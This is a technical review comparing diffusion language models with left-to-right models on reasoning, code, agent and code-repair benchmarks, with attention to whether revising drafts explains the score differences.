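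Reading order is also unrelated to how a Sudoku is solved. Models learn from solutions and programs that people wrote so that most steps follow from earlier ones, which makes left to right a reasonable solving order for most of this text. Countdown is in between, because each equation uses earlier results but the first one requires planning.

The measures also differ, because the main puzzle results count single answers while the flexibility trap appears only after several attempts. In Olausson and colleagues' tests on HumanEval, left-to-right order overtook LLaDA's usual free order somewhere between 8 and 16 attempts, so someone who wants one answer from LLaDA would still do better with free order.

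### Order and revision

None of the samplers in the flexibility-trap experiments could change a token after accepting it. Ni and colleagues leave revising accepted tokens to future work.

Revision could reduce the harm from a bad order, because a model that filled in the numpy code too early could replace it later. It might also add variety, as it did in LED, where turning on editing raised pass@256. But a sampler that reopens only low-confidence tokens could remove unusual choices, much as LLaDA's rule does. WINO, which works this way, made LLaDA's answers less varied.

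*Breaking Diffusion* (2026) examines revision more directly on Countdown. It compares its method, which refines a complete draft, with four other diffusion models of the same size. Two are masked models, including MGDM, and two start from random tokens, including SUNDAE. The paper concludes that refining complete drafts works well for this kind of arithmetic. But the models also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of revision, just as the earlier Countdown results couldn't isolate the effect of order.

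To separate the effect of order from the effect of revision, researchers would need to run the same network in each order, with and without revision. The network would have to be good at replacing its own mistakes. Otherwise, the test would mostly repeat the result for WINO, where the model usually wrote the same token back.

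## Benchmark comparisons on reasoning and code

Most published comparisons are between two finished models that differ in much more than how they generate text. The best-matched comparisons run the same weights both ways. Pairs of models that share a starting point and training data are the next best matched, followed by pairs that share little more than their size. Commercial models are the least well matched, because their developers disclose almost nothing.

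### DiffusionGemma and the model it came from

After Google DeepMind converted Gemma 4 to diffusion, the new weights could still write from left to right. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* therefore gives three scores for each benchmark: the original Gemma 4, the converted weights writing left to right, and the same weights generating by diffusion. The drop from the first score to the second is the cost of conversion. The drop from the second to the third is the cost of switching to diffusion. With thinking on, the results are:

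| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | Converted, left to right | Converted, diffusion | Lost in conversion | Lost in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Putnam (university mathematics) | 81.0 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
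| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| LBPP (programming) | 89.5 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Switching to diffusion accounts for 79% of the loss on AIME but only 29% on LiveCodeBench. Across nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, conversion lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points and switching lowered them by 5.6. Across five coding tests, conversion lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points and switching by 3.0.

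Google DeepMind ran the converted weights on 20 benchmarks, with and without thinking. Left-to-right writing scored higher in 37 of the 40 comparisons, and one was a tie. Diffusion scored 0.2 points higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with thinking on. It also scored higher on LiveCodeBench with thinking off, by 60.6 to 58.3.

The LiveCodeBench exception is small. The difference would be four problems if the test had 175, as the scores suggest. With thinking off, left-to-right writing scored 2.2 to 5.2 points higher on the other four coding tests. The original Gemma 4 scored 72.6 on LiveCodeBench with thinking off, so diffusion regained only a small part of the points lost in conversion.

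Revision should help most with thinking off, because the model then has less room to work out an answer before giving it. Consistent with this, the gap between diffusion and left-to-right writing on the nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 2.7 points without thinking and 5.6 with it. This could be because revision makes up for some of the missing reasoning, or because shorter replies give diffusion fewer chances to go wrong.

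### What the three scores leave mixed together

The loss from switching doesn't measure diffusion alone, because it also includes anything the network had not yet learned about diffusion. The conversion was short and aimed at speed. Google DeepMind lists both among the likely causes of the gap, along with the mix of training data the network inherited from Gemma 4.

The models' answers also differed in length. With thinking on, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens across seven benchmarks, while the converted weights averaged 5,184 when writing left to right and 4,001 when using diffusion. Training for speed had cut DiffusionGemma's answers to nearly half their previous length. Longer reasoning usually improves accuracy on hard problems, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that DiffusionGemma misses some of that improvement because its answers are shorter.

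A similar effect may explain the AIME results without thinking. Gemma 4 scored 80.0, while the converted weights scored 57.5 writing left to right and 50.8 with diffusion. Conversion lowered the score by 22.5 points and switching to diffusion by only 6.7, the reverse of the pattern with thinking on. Gemma 4's replies without thinking averaged 1,816 tokens, compared with 1,025 for the converted weights writing left to right, so Gemma 4 may have done more of its working in the visible reply.

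Diffusion trailed left-to-right writing by more on benchmarks that needed long answers. On six of the text benchmarks, its answers averaged under 1,500 tokens and it trailed by at most 3.7 points. On seven others, its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and it trailed by 2.3 points on LiveCodeBench and by 4.8 to 15.1 points on the other six.

An average AIME answer of 6,445 tokens fills about 25 blocks, so a mistake in an early, frozen block can cause errors in many later ones. But the tests with long answers are also harder, which makes any weakness easier to see, so length may not be the cause.

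### What more steps buy

If stopping too early causes the gap, letting DiffusionGemma refine each block for longer should close it. Its stopping rule usually ends refinement well before the 48-step limit, after an average of 12.6 steps on AIME, 13.8 on LiveCodeBench and 9.1 on GSM8K.

When Google DeepMind turned off the stopping rule and held the temperature at 1, the average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose steadily only up to that limit. This suggests that the model had few useful corrections left to make beyond it.

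Before it was trained for speed, the model did better with more steps, but even with many steps it was somewhat worse than Gemma 4 at advanced reasoning and code. Errors from writing in parallel should be rare with that many steps, so they probably don't explain the whole gap. The short conversion remains a likely cause.

Google recommends the standard Gemma 4 for applications that need the highest quality.

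### Stable-DiffCoder and Seed-Coder

The best-known result in diffusion's favour on code comes from ByteDance. In *Stable-DiffCoder*, Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026) converted the company's 8-billion-parameter left-to-right code model, Seed-Coder, to masked diffusion with blocks of four tokens.

The two models share an architecture and most of their training history. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a training collection of 6 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues started from a Seed-Coder checkpoint saved before the final phase of training, in which developers lower the learning rate. They trained it by diffusion on 1.3 trillion tokens sampled from Seed-Coder's later training data, then fine-tuned it on the same examples as Seed-Coder.

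The comparison isn't exactly matched, because the baseline is the released Seed-Coder rather than a left-to-right model trained from the same checkpoint and on the same 1.3 trillion tokens as Stable-DiffCoder. The fine-tuned Seed-Coder also went through preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Stable-DiffCoder did not, which probably gives Seed-Coder an advantage.

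| Test | Seed-Coder | Stable-DiffCoder |
|---|---|---|
| *Before fine-tuning* | | |
| HumanEval | 77.4 | 79.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.3 | 73.8 |
| MBPP+ | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| *After fine-tuning* | | |
| HumanEval+ | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| MHPP (harder Python problems) | 36.2 | 42.4 |
| BigCodeBench, hard set | 26.4 | 31.8 |
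| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's input) | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| NaturalCodeBench (real users' requests) | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 24.7 | 23.5 |

Stable-DiffCoder scored higher on most tests, and some of the gains are too large to explain by luck on a few problems. But it scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent contest problems to reduce the chance that a model has seen them in training.

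Fan and colleagues credit these gains to the training, in which the network trains on each program with many different parts hidden and so learns more from the same text. Revision can't explain the gains, because Stable-DiffCoder is a masked model that keeps the tokens it has filled in. Bidirectional context can explain little, because with blocks of four tokens the model can use at most three tokens to the right of a blank.

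Before fine-tuning, Stable-DiffCoder led the left-to-right model by 16.5 points in C# and 10.5 in PHP, which were rare in the training data, but trailed by 4.5 in JavaScript and 2.6 in TypeScript. Fine-tuning then added many examples in the rare languages, and the advantage disappeared. Across 13 languages, both fine-tuned models averaged 75.3.

Hiding parts of the text can also train the network to give wrong answers. Fan and colleagues give the example of a text that reads "a = 1, b = 2, a + b = 3; a = 3, b = 4, a + b = 7". Suppose the program hides everything after "b = 2" except the final "a + b =". The visible text then gives a = 1 and b = 2, but training rewards the network for predicting 7. If the program hides only the 3 in the first sum, the visible text determines the answer, and the network can learn addition.

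They tested this concern on a smaller model with 2.5 billion parameters, comparing three ways of teaching it new code with the same amount of computation. Teaching the code left to right and then converting the model to full bidirectional diffusion worked best, while converting it straight away worked worst. They therefore recommend training the model left to right on new material, then improving it with a stage of diffusion with small blocks.

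### Equal computation and limited data

Scaling studies offer cleaner comparisons because they train every model from scratch on the same data. They usually measure loss, the average prediction error per token of unseen text, rather than answers to problems. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models, by training about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters.

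The measure is the compute multiple

c = C_diffusion / C_left-to-right

where each C is the training computation needed to reach the same loss. For left-to-right models, the lowest loss with computation C was about 40.95 × C^(−0.0618), so ten times the computation lowers it by only 13%. With 10²⁰ operations, left-to-right models reached a loss of about 2.38 and plain masked models about 2.78. The masked loss is only 17% higher, but a left-to-right model can reach 2.78 with about a thirteenth of the computation.

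The result depends on how researchers score the diffusion model and how they build it. The older method averages over random filling orders, which these models don't use in practice, and gives a multiple of 17.8. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the exact probability of each text when the model fills its most confident position first. That alone lowered the multiple to 12.8 for the same trained models. Blocks lowered it further, as did an architecture that uses separate layers for finished and damaged text:

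| Block size | Shared layers | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | – |
| 32 tokens | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Diffusion therefore takes much less compute to train than the old figure suggests, but the savings come largely from making it more like left-to-right writing. With a block of one token, it would be next-token prediction. Smaller blocks also leave less text open to revision, so developers have to trade some range of revision for lower training compute.

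Kinds of diffusion that can revise more freely seem to need even more computation. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Sahoo and colleagues that uniform diffusion needs 23 times as much computation as left-to-right training, compared with about 14 times for masked diffusion in the same work. Both figures come from the older scoring method.

Models with lower loss also gave better answers. On eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, the left-to-right models scored highest and the plain masked models lowest at the three largest training budgets. The study is strong evidence about how efficiently these models learn, but neither measure tests how well they could repair a draft. To compute the loss, the program reveals the correct tokens one at a time, so the text never contains a mistake to correct.

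Wang and colleagues cite two studies, by Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, in which masked diffusion eventually overtook left-to-right training when text was scarce and models had to train on the same data many times. Left-to-right models begin to memorise repeated text, whereas a diffusion model trains on it with different parts masked each time.

A model may not need to write by diffusion to gain this advantage. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which diffusion-style changes to the training text reduce memorisation in left-to-right models, without changing their architecture or the order in which they write. If such changes bring the same benefit, the success of diffusion with limited data is evidence that varied training examples help, as in Stable-DiffCoder, rather than evidence that revision helps.

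### A matched model that keeps the whole block open

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Sigma is a closer test of whether leaving text open to change helps. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma represents each token as a point in a 16-dimensional space. It starts a block of 32 tokens as random points, moves all of them at every step, and turns them into words only at the end, so any word in the block can change until then.

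Yang and colleagues compared Sigma with a masked diffusion model and a left-to-right model with the same transformer design and matching parameter counts and computation. They started from left-to-right weights already trained on a trillion tokens, then trained Sigma on about 300 billion more. They report that Sigma beat both models on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP after this training, and on MATH-500 and AIME after fine-tuning. The largest consistent gains were on code.

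Among well-matched comparisons, this result is the most favourable to a model that can keep changing its draft. But Sigma also relies on two methods of sharpening its predictions, which Yang and colleagues call essential for accurate reasoning and code. One of them, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between what the network predicts with and without the context. We can't attribute the gains to the ability to revise without knowing how much came from this sharpening and whether equally careful tuning would have helped the other models.

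Sigma was also trained with a left-to-right loss alongside its diffusion loss. The added loss made training more stable and, when the two were balanced well, improved the diffusion predictions, so even Sigma's success comes partly from next-token prediction.

### iLLaDA and Qwen2.5

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, a model with about 8 billion parameters that follows the same approach as LLaDA. It was trained with masked diffusion throughout, on 12 trillion tokens compared with LLaDA's 2.3 trillion. The paper compares iLLaDA with Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model trained on 18 trillion tokens.

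| Test | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| MBPP | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average of all tests | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The averages cover eight tests for the base models and seven for the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, iLLaDA's small lead came from general tests and school mathematics, and the model already trailed by about 6 points on both coding tests. Some of the general tests are multiple-choice. Nie and colleagues scored these with a confidence rule, which raised iLLaDA's results on two of them by 0.6 and 2.3 points over the usual likelihood score.

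After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 led iLLaDA by 10 points on average and by about 19 to 21 points on MATH and code. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, but it can't explain why iLLaDA already trailed on code before fine-tuning.

The models also differ in training data, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully matched. It still shows that a model trained from scratch on masked diffusion can perform about as well overall as a good left-to-right model from 2024. Like LLaDA, iLLaDA never changes a token it has accepted, so its results don't depend on revision either.

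### Mercury 2 and the strongest models

Inception's Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from February 2026, has some of the highest published scores for diffusion models. In Google DeepMind's tests, Mercury 2 at high reasoning effort scored 91.7 on AIME 2026 and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench v6, while Gemma 4 scored 88.3 and 77.1.

Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on only three of the 16 benchmarks with results for both models: AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, a contest programming benchmark. It trailed by 7.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 15.9 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Gemma 4 activates only 3.8 billion parameters per token. Inception doesn't disclose Mercury 2's size, so Mercury 2 may use much more computation per token than Gemma 4.

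Mercury 2 also scored lower than Gemma 4 on two private tests that Google DeepMind uses to avoid leaked questions, with 82.7 against 87.2 in mathematics and 79.1 against 96.3 in code. The gap in code is surprising because Mercury 2 scored 98.2 on HumanEval. Public test questions may have been in Mercury 2's training data, or the private test's format may suit Google's own models.

Formatting problems can badly distort the scores in such tables. In the same tests, LLaDA2.1-flash solved 80.0% of the competition problems in AIME but only 45.0% of the much easier school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A model that does so well on AIME can almost certainly do school arithmetic, so the low score probably comes from the prompt, the answer format or the stopping rule. DiffusionGemma had a similar problem on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, where it scored 54.3 with thinking and 66.0 without because it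 sometimes failed to mark the end of its reasoning.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 are far ahead of DiffusionGemma. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) reports a score of 11.9% with a search tool on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. But Gemma 4, which writes left to right, scored only 17.2% with search, so most of the gap is between small open models and the leading ones, regardless of how the small model writes.

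### Diffusion models as agents

Across τ²-Bench's three kinds of simulated customer service, Gemma 4 averaged 68.2, while the converted weights averaged 60.4 when generating left to right and 56.2 when generating by diffusion. Conversion therefore accounts for about two thirds of the loss, unlike on AIME. The retraining seems to have damaged skills that matter for using tools, such as following a procedure over many turns, and changing how the model generates text doesn't restore them.

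Without tools, DiffusionGemma scored 11.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and Gemma 4 scored 8.7%. Adding a search tool raised Gemma 4's score by 8.5 points but DiffusionGemma's by only 0.9.

Studies of other diffusion models reached different conclusions. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested diffusion models on long plans in simulated environments and on calling tools in an exact format. It concluded that current diffusion models are not reliable agents, especially over several turns, and that imprecise tool calls often make the task fail. The models' speed did not make up for these failures.

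*DLLM Agent* (2026) reports a result more favourable to diffusion models, from a better-matched comparison. It fine-tuned a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same agent data and ran them in the same workflow. The diffusion agent tended to settle on a course of action earlier, with fewer repeated tool calls and detours. The two findings are compatible if diffusion models need training on agent tasks before they can call tools reliably.

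Both kinds of agent choose one action at a time from the history so far, so revision can help only while the model writes a single action or the reasoning before it. This limits how much planning with bidirectional context could explain the fewer detours.

### Why these scores can't isolate revision

The comparisons with public designs line up as follows, from the best matched to the worst:

| Comparison | What the two sides share | Can the diffusion model revise? | Which scored higher |
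|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion and left to right | The weights | Yes, within 256 tokens | Left to right |
| Sigma and its left-to-right baseline | Design, size and computation | Yes, within 32 tokens | Diffusion |
| Stable-DiffCoder and Seed-Coder | Design, early training and fine-tuning data | No | Diffusion on most tests |
| iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 | Approximate size | No | Level at first, left to right after fine-tuning |

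Some diffusion models have beaten left-to-right models without using revision, and others have lost to them despite using it. These results don't show that revision is useless, because each combines the effects of training, bidirectional context, writing order, writing in parallel, answer length and computation. Revision may have raised DiffusionGemma's score, and adding it might have increased Stable-DiffCoder's gains.

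Changes to training alone can affect benchmark scores. Masked training can blank tokens anywhere in a text, while a model in use is always given the user's whole request. In *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the beginning of each training text intact, damaged only the rest, and added next-token prediction on the intact part. Scores on reasoning and code improved in several model families, although the method of generating text stayed the same. Someone who compared only the finished models could easily have credited the improvement to better refinement of drafts.

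A test of revision has to compare the same weights with revision on and off, at several speeds, as researchers have done for LLaDA and LLaDA2.1. In DiffusionGemma, revision could be turned off by making the sampler keep every token it accepts, with no other changes to the sampler. The network would also need some training under that rule, since it was trained on drafts that change.

Such a test might show only a small effect on short programs, because DiffusionGemma changed few accepted tokens in the HumanEval+ traces by Mann and colleagues.

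## Editing, completing and repairing existing code

When a diffusion model edits existing code, it can start with the code on both sides of the change, rather than with only blanks after the user's request. Bidirectional context and revision should therefore be most likely to help with this kind of task.

Editing covers three tasks that make different demands on a model. This Python function from HumanEval checks whether n is prime:

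```
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for k in range(2, n - 1):
        if n % k == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

- **Filling a known gap.** Someone deletes the condition `n % k == 0` and marks the place, and the model writes what is missing.
- **Fixing an unknown error.** The function contains a mistake somewhere, and the model has to find it and correct it.
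- **Carrying out an instruction.** The user asks for a change, such as ending the loop at the square root of n, and the model has to work out which lines to alter.

Filling a gap in code requires using the context before and after it, but not revising that context. Fixing an error or following an editing instruction means changing existing code.

### Gaps of unknown length

A left-to-right model can use the code on both sides of a gap if both sides come before the missing part in its input. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts each training text into three parts and moves the middle part to the end. The model reads the beginning and the ending, with markers between them, and then writes the middle from left to right until it produces an end token. *DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumbersome workaround because it breaks up the natural order of the text and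 needs special prompts.

A masked diffusion model can fill a gap in place, but someone has to choose the number of blanks. Dream-Coder, a diffusion model for code with 7 billion parameters, filled 93.3% of single-line gaps correctly when it received exactly as many blanks as the original code had tokens. It filled 55.5% correctly with 64 blanks and 24.9% with four. The correct code doesn't fit if there are too few blanks, and the model adds code that doesn't belong if there are too many.

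DreamOn adds two special predictions. "Expand" turns one blank into two, and "delete" removes a blank. Suppose the missing text is `n % k == 0`, counted as five tokens, and the program starts with three blanks. The model might fill the first with "n" and then predict "expand" twice, which leaves four blanks for the remaining four tokens.

To teach these predictions, Wu and colleagues merged some neighbouring blanks in the training text into a single blank whose correct answer was "expand". They also added up to 64 surplus blanks at the end of each gap, with "delete" as the correct answer. The training took about five hours on eight GPUs. The results below are for gaps in HumanEval solutions, where a program checks each answer by running tests:

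| Model | Single-line gaps | Multi-line gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder, 64 blanks | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Dream-Coder, correct number of blanks | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Dream-Coder with DreamOn, starting from 64 blanks | 92.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, left to right | 92.6% | 58.7% |
| Seed-Coder 8B, left to right | 89.7% | 59.3% |

With DreamOn, the diffusion model matches the left-to-right models on single-line gaps and beats them by about 4.5 points on longer ones. That lead depends on how many blanks it starts with. It scored 56.9% on multi-line gaps when it started from 16 blanks and 50.2% when it started from four, so the user's guess at the length still matters. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 110,000 Python solutions with gaps, while the left-to-right models received no matching fine-tuning. On another test, which requires the exact original text, DreamOn scored 79.0%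 and Qwen2.5-Coder 79.8%.

Dream-Coder's 69.0% isn't a clear win for diffusion, because the model was given the correct number of blanks. The length is a hint about the answer, and the left-to-right models weren't given that hint.

None of these models changes a token after writing it, though DreamOn can add or remove blanks. The comparison therefore tests two ways of using the text after a gap, and they perform about equally well.

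### Errors planted in working programs

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, built a test of error repair called the Code Revision Benchmark. They started from the correct solutions to HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both, and replaced one to five tokens in each solution with others of the same kind:

| Kind of error | Original | Corrupted | Effect |
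|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | `if n % k == 0:` | `if n % k != 0:` | 7 no longer counts as prime |
| Identifier | `range(2, n - 1)` | `range(2, k - 1)` | k has no value yet, so the program crashes |
| Literal | `if n < 2:` | `if n < 0:` | 1 counts as prime |

Each replacement has as many tokens as the original, so the rest of the code stays in position. Because some replacements don't break the code, the benchmark's program runs every corrupted solution against the tests and keeps only those that fail.

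The benchmark scores two abilities:

- **Locating the error.** The network reads the whole program once and assigns a probability to every token in the body of the function. The score is how often the planted error has the lowest probability.
- **Repairing it.** The sampler blanks every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and fills the blanks on the next run of the network. It can repeat this for several rounds. A repair counts only if the final program passes all the tests.

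Standard masked models locate errors poorly. When one error was planted in each program, LLaDA gave it the lowest probability in 17.8% of cases and Dream in 9.4%. The error was among the five lowest in 77.0% of cases for LLaDA and 59.0% for Dream. This is again because masked training scores only the predictions for blanks, so the network doesn't learn to assign low probability to wrong tokens that are already visible. In one example, the network assigned equal probability to a correct variable, i, and an undefined one, j.

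A model can still repair programs when it locates errors poorly. Dream repaired 77.6% of the programs in one round, compared with 55.2% for LLaDA, although Dream ranked the error lowest only half as often. The sampler blanks tokens that score below 0.9, so the error doesn't have to rank lowest. Blanking some correct tokens too does little damage if the network fills them in correctly again, but the damage can add up over several rounds. Dream's repair rate fell to 73.2% after four rounds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the sampler overwriting correct tokens.

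### What corrective training changes

Zhang and colleagues continued training masked models on text with two kinds of damage. Their program blanks some tokens as usual, then replaces 10% of the remaining visible tokens with random ones. The loss is

L = L_mask + 0.1 × L_wrong

where L_mask is the average of −log p(xᵢ | z) over the blanks, and L_wrong is the same average over the randomly replaced tokens. To lower the second part, the network has to raise the probability of the original token, which takes probability away from the wrong one in its place.

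Correct visible tokens don't enter the loss. Adding them to it, as BERT's training does, made the model more confident everywhere. The model had half a billion parameters, and with this change 53% of the faulty programs had no token below the confidence threshold in the first round, compared with 44% without it. After four rounds, the model had repaired 18.2% of programs with the change and 20.5% without it. The difference is modest and comes from one training run of each kind. It also applies only to samplers that blank low-confidence tokens. LLaDA2.1 was also trained on correct visible tokens, but its sampler looks for a confident alternative instead.

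The main comparison used LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions on the same data for the same number of steps, one with the ordinary masked loss and one with the corrective loss. Location scores are for HumanEval programs only, and repair scores are averages over all four sets:

| Training | Error has the lowest probability | Repaired after one round | Repaired after four rounds |
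|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Corrective | 60.8% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

Corrective training made the model four times as likely to rank the error lowest and raised its repair score by 12.5 points in one round. This is one of the best-controlled results on revision, because only the loss differs.

The corrective version's lead nearly disappears after four rounds, partly because of the scoring. Both versions had learned from their training data to mark code blocks with a line of backticks. In later rounds, the corrective version often wrote that marker into a blank first line. The scoring program discards everything after the marker, which left only an empty function to test. Each 8-billion-parameter result also comes from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues trained each version of the small model three times, and the corrective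 one repaired 28.6% of programs after four rounds, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary one.

The corrupted operator shows how a repair works. After corrective training, LLaDA gave planted errors an average probability of 0.192 and correct tokens an average of 0.969. If the line `if n % k != 0:` behaves like the average, the repair goes as follows:

1. The network reads the whole function. The description above the line asks for a primality test, and the line below it returns False. Together they make "!=" implausible, and the network gives it a probability of about 0.19. The tokens around it get about 0.97.
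2. Only "!=" falls below 0.9, so the sampler blanks it and the line becomes `if n % k □ 0:`.
3. The network runs again, "==" is now the likeliest token for the blank, and the sampler writes it.
4. The benchmark runs the tests, and the function passes.

The line below the error helps reveal it, so bidirectional context is useful here. A standard masked model might give "!=" a probability of 0.95, and the sampler would then never blank it.

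### From planted errors to real ones

Random replacements are easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with errors that are harder to spot, taking the wrong tokens from the original model's five most likely predictions. On this version, corrective training kept 72% of its lead over ordinary training in repairs after four rounds, but only about half of its lead in ranking the error lowest.

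The models also repaired almost none of the incorrect programs they had written themselves, and neither ordinary nor corrective training helped. These programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, while a benchmark program with one planted error differs by one. Some of the difference can come from a different approach to the problem, so not all 59 tokens are necessarily mistakes. Still, a model that revises its own code has to fix errors of this kind. The result agrees with the re-evaluation of WINO, Saber and COVER, where LLaDA identified its doubtful tokens but had no better replacements.

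The method also can't add a missing token or remove an extra one, which Wang and colleagues addressed with Levenshtein editing.

### Repair by adding noise

Another approach skips the search for the error. Singh, Verbruggen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion is a code repair operator and generator*, noticed that the last steps of a diffusion model for code look like small repairs. In one run, a spreadsheet formula contained `[TotalAmount]` three quarters of the way through, and by the end the model had added the missing table name to make it `Orders[TotalAmount]`. They therefore fed broken code into the middle of the diffusion process.

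Their model, CodeFusion, has only 60 million parameters and works on a numerical version of the code. To repair a broken snippet c, the program computes

x = √a × E(c) + √(1 − a) × ε

where E(c) is the numerical version of the snippet, ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the snippet survives. The model then removes the noise as if x were one of its own unfinished drafts. With too little noise the error stays, and with too much the model changes code that was right.

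The tests covered about 200 snippets in each of three languages, all with errors of syntax, such as a missing bracket:

| Language | CodeFusion, one answer chosen by vote | CodeFusion, right at any noise level | Codex (2021) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.4% | 68.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Excel | 59.1% | 63.4% | 67% | 75% |
| PowerShell | 18.2% | 21.2% | 10% | 24% |

Singh and colleagues compare the "any noise level" figures with the single answers of Codex and GPT-4o, two left-to-right models from OpenAI. This favours CodeFusion because it gets a new attempt at each noise level. When a vote picks CodeFusion's answer, its lead over Codex on Python shrinks from 8 points to about 2. For Python, a repair also counted if the code was valid and differed from the broken version by fewer than five tokens, whether or not it did what the programmer wanted. CodeFusion's result is still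 strong for such a small model with no training on repair.

Singh and colleagues also used the same unfinished drafts, paired with the finished code, to train three ordinary repair models. This improved the models' repairs by 2.5% to 3.5% compared with training on artificial errors from other sources.

### Following an instruction to edit

*Seed Diffusion* (2025) describes a diffusion model for code that ByteDance trained partly on edits. For the first 80% of the diffusion training, ByteDance only blanked out tokens. For the last 20%, it also damaged the code with random insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a tenth of the length of the text, and trained the model to restore the original. These edits were meant to stop the model from treating every visible token as correct.

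Two tests of editing gave opposite results. Seed-Coder, ByteDance's left-to-right model, is the natural comparison because Seed Diffusion used the same methods for preparing data:

| Test | Seed Diffusion | Seed-Coder 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanItEdit | 54.3% | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Aider | 44.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |

In CanItEdit, the model gets a program and an instruction to change it, and hidden tests check the result. Seed Diffusion solved about four more of the 105 problems than Seed-Coder. In Aider, the model completes exercises in an existing file and gets a second try if the tests fail. Seed Diffusion solved about 17 fewer of these 133 exercises than Seed-Coder.

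The tasks may explain some of this. Most Aider exercises start from an empty outline of a function, so the model mainly writes new code. Seed Diffusion also trailed Seed-Coder by 2.7 points on a test of new code in 13 languages. Its lead on CanItEdit may therefore reflect a benefit specific to editing. But the lead is only four problems, and ByteDance doesn't report results for a version without the edit-based training.

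Editing can improve without revision, too. Fan and colleagues report that diffusion training improved editing in Stable-DiffCoder, which never changes a token it has accepted.

### Predicting the next edit

Code editors now offer to make the programmer's next change. If someone adds an argument to a function, the editor may suggest adding it wherever the program calls that function. The editor's model bases these suggestions on the recent edits, the current file and the cursor position.

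Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Diffusion*, built a diffusion model for editing code at ByteDance. It starts from the existing code instead of blanks or noise. In each round, the network gives every token one of four labels: keep it, delete it, insert a blank before it, or replace it with a blank. It fills the blanks in the next round, labels the new tokens the same way, and repeats until nothing changes. It can rename a variable in three places at once and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

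Xu and colleagues compared it with the left-to-right model that ByteDance had been using in its editor and with Mercury-Coder, Inception's diffusion model:

| Measure | Left to right | Mercury-Coder | Diff Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit when one was needed | 45.9% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| No edit when none was needed | 91.7% | 54.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct edit across several lines | 68.4% | 36.8% | 73.7% |
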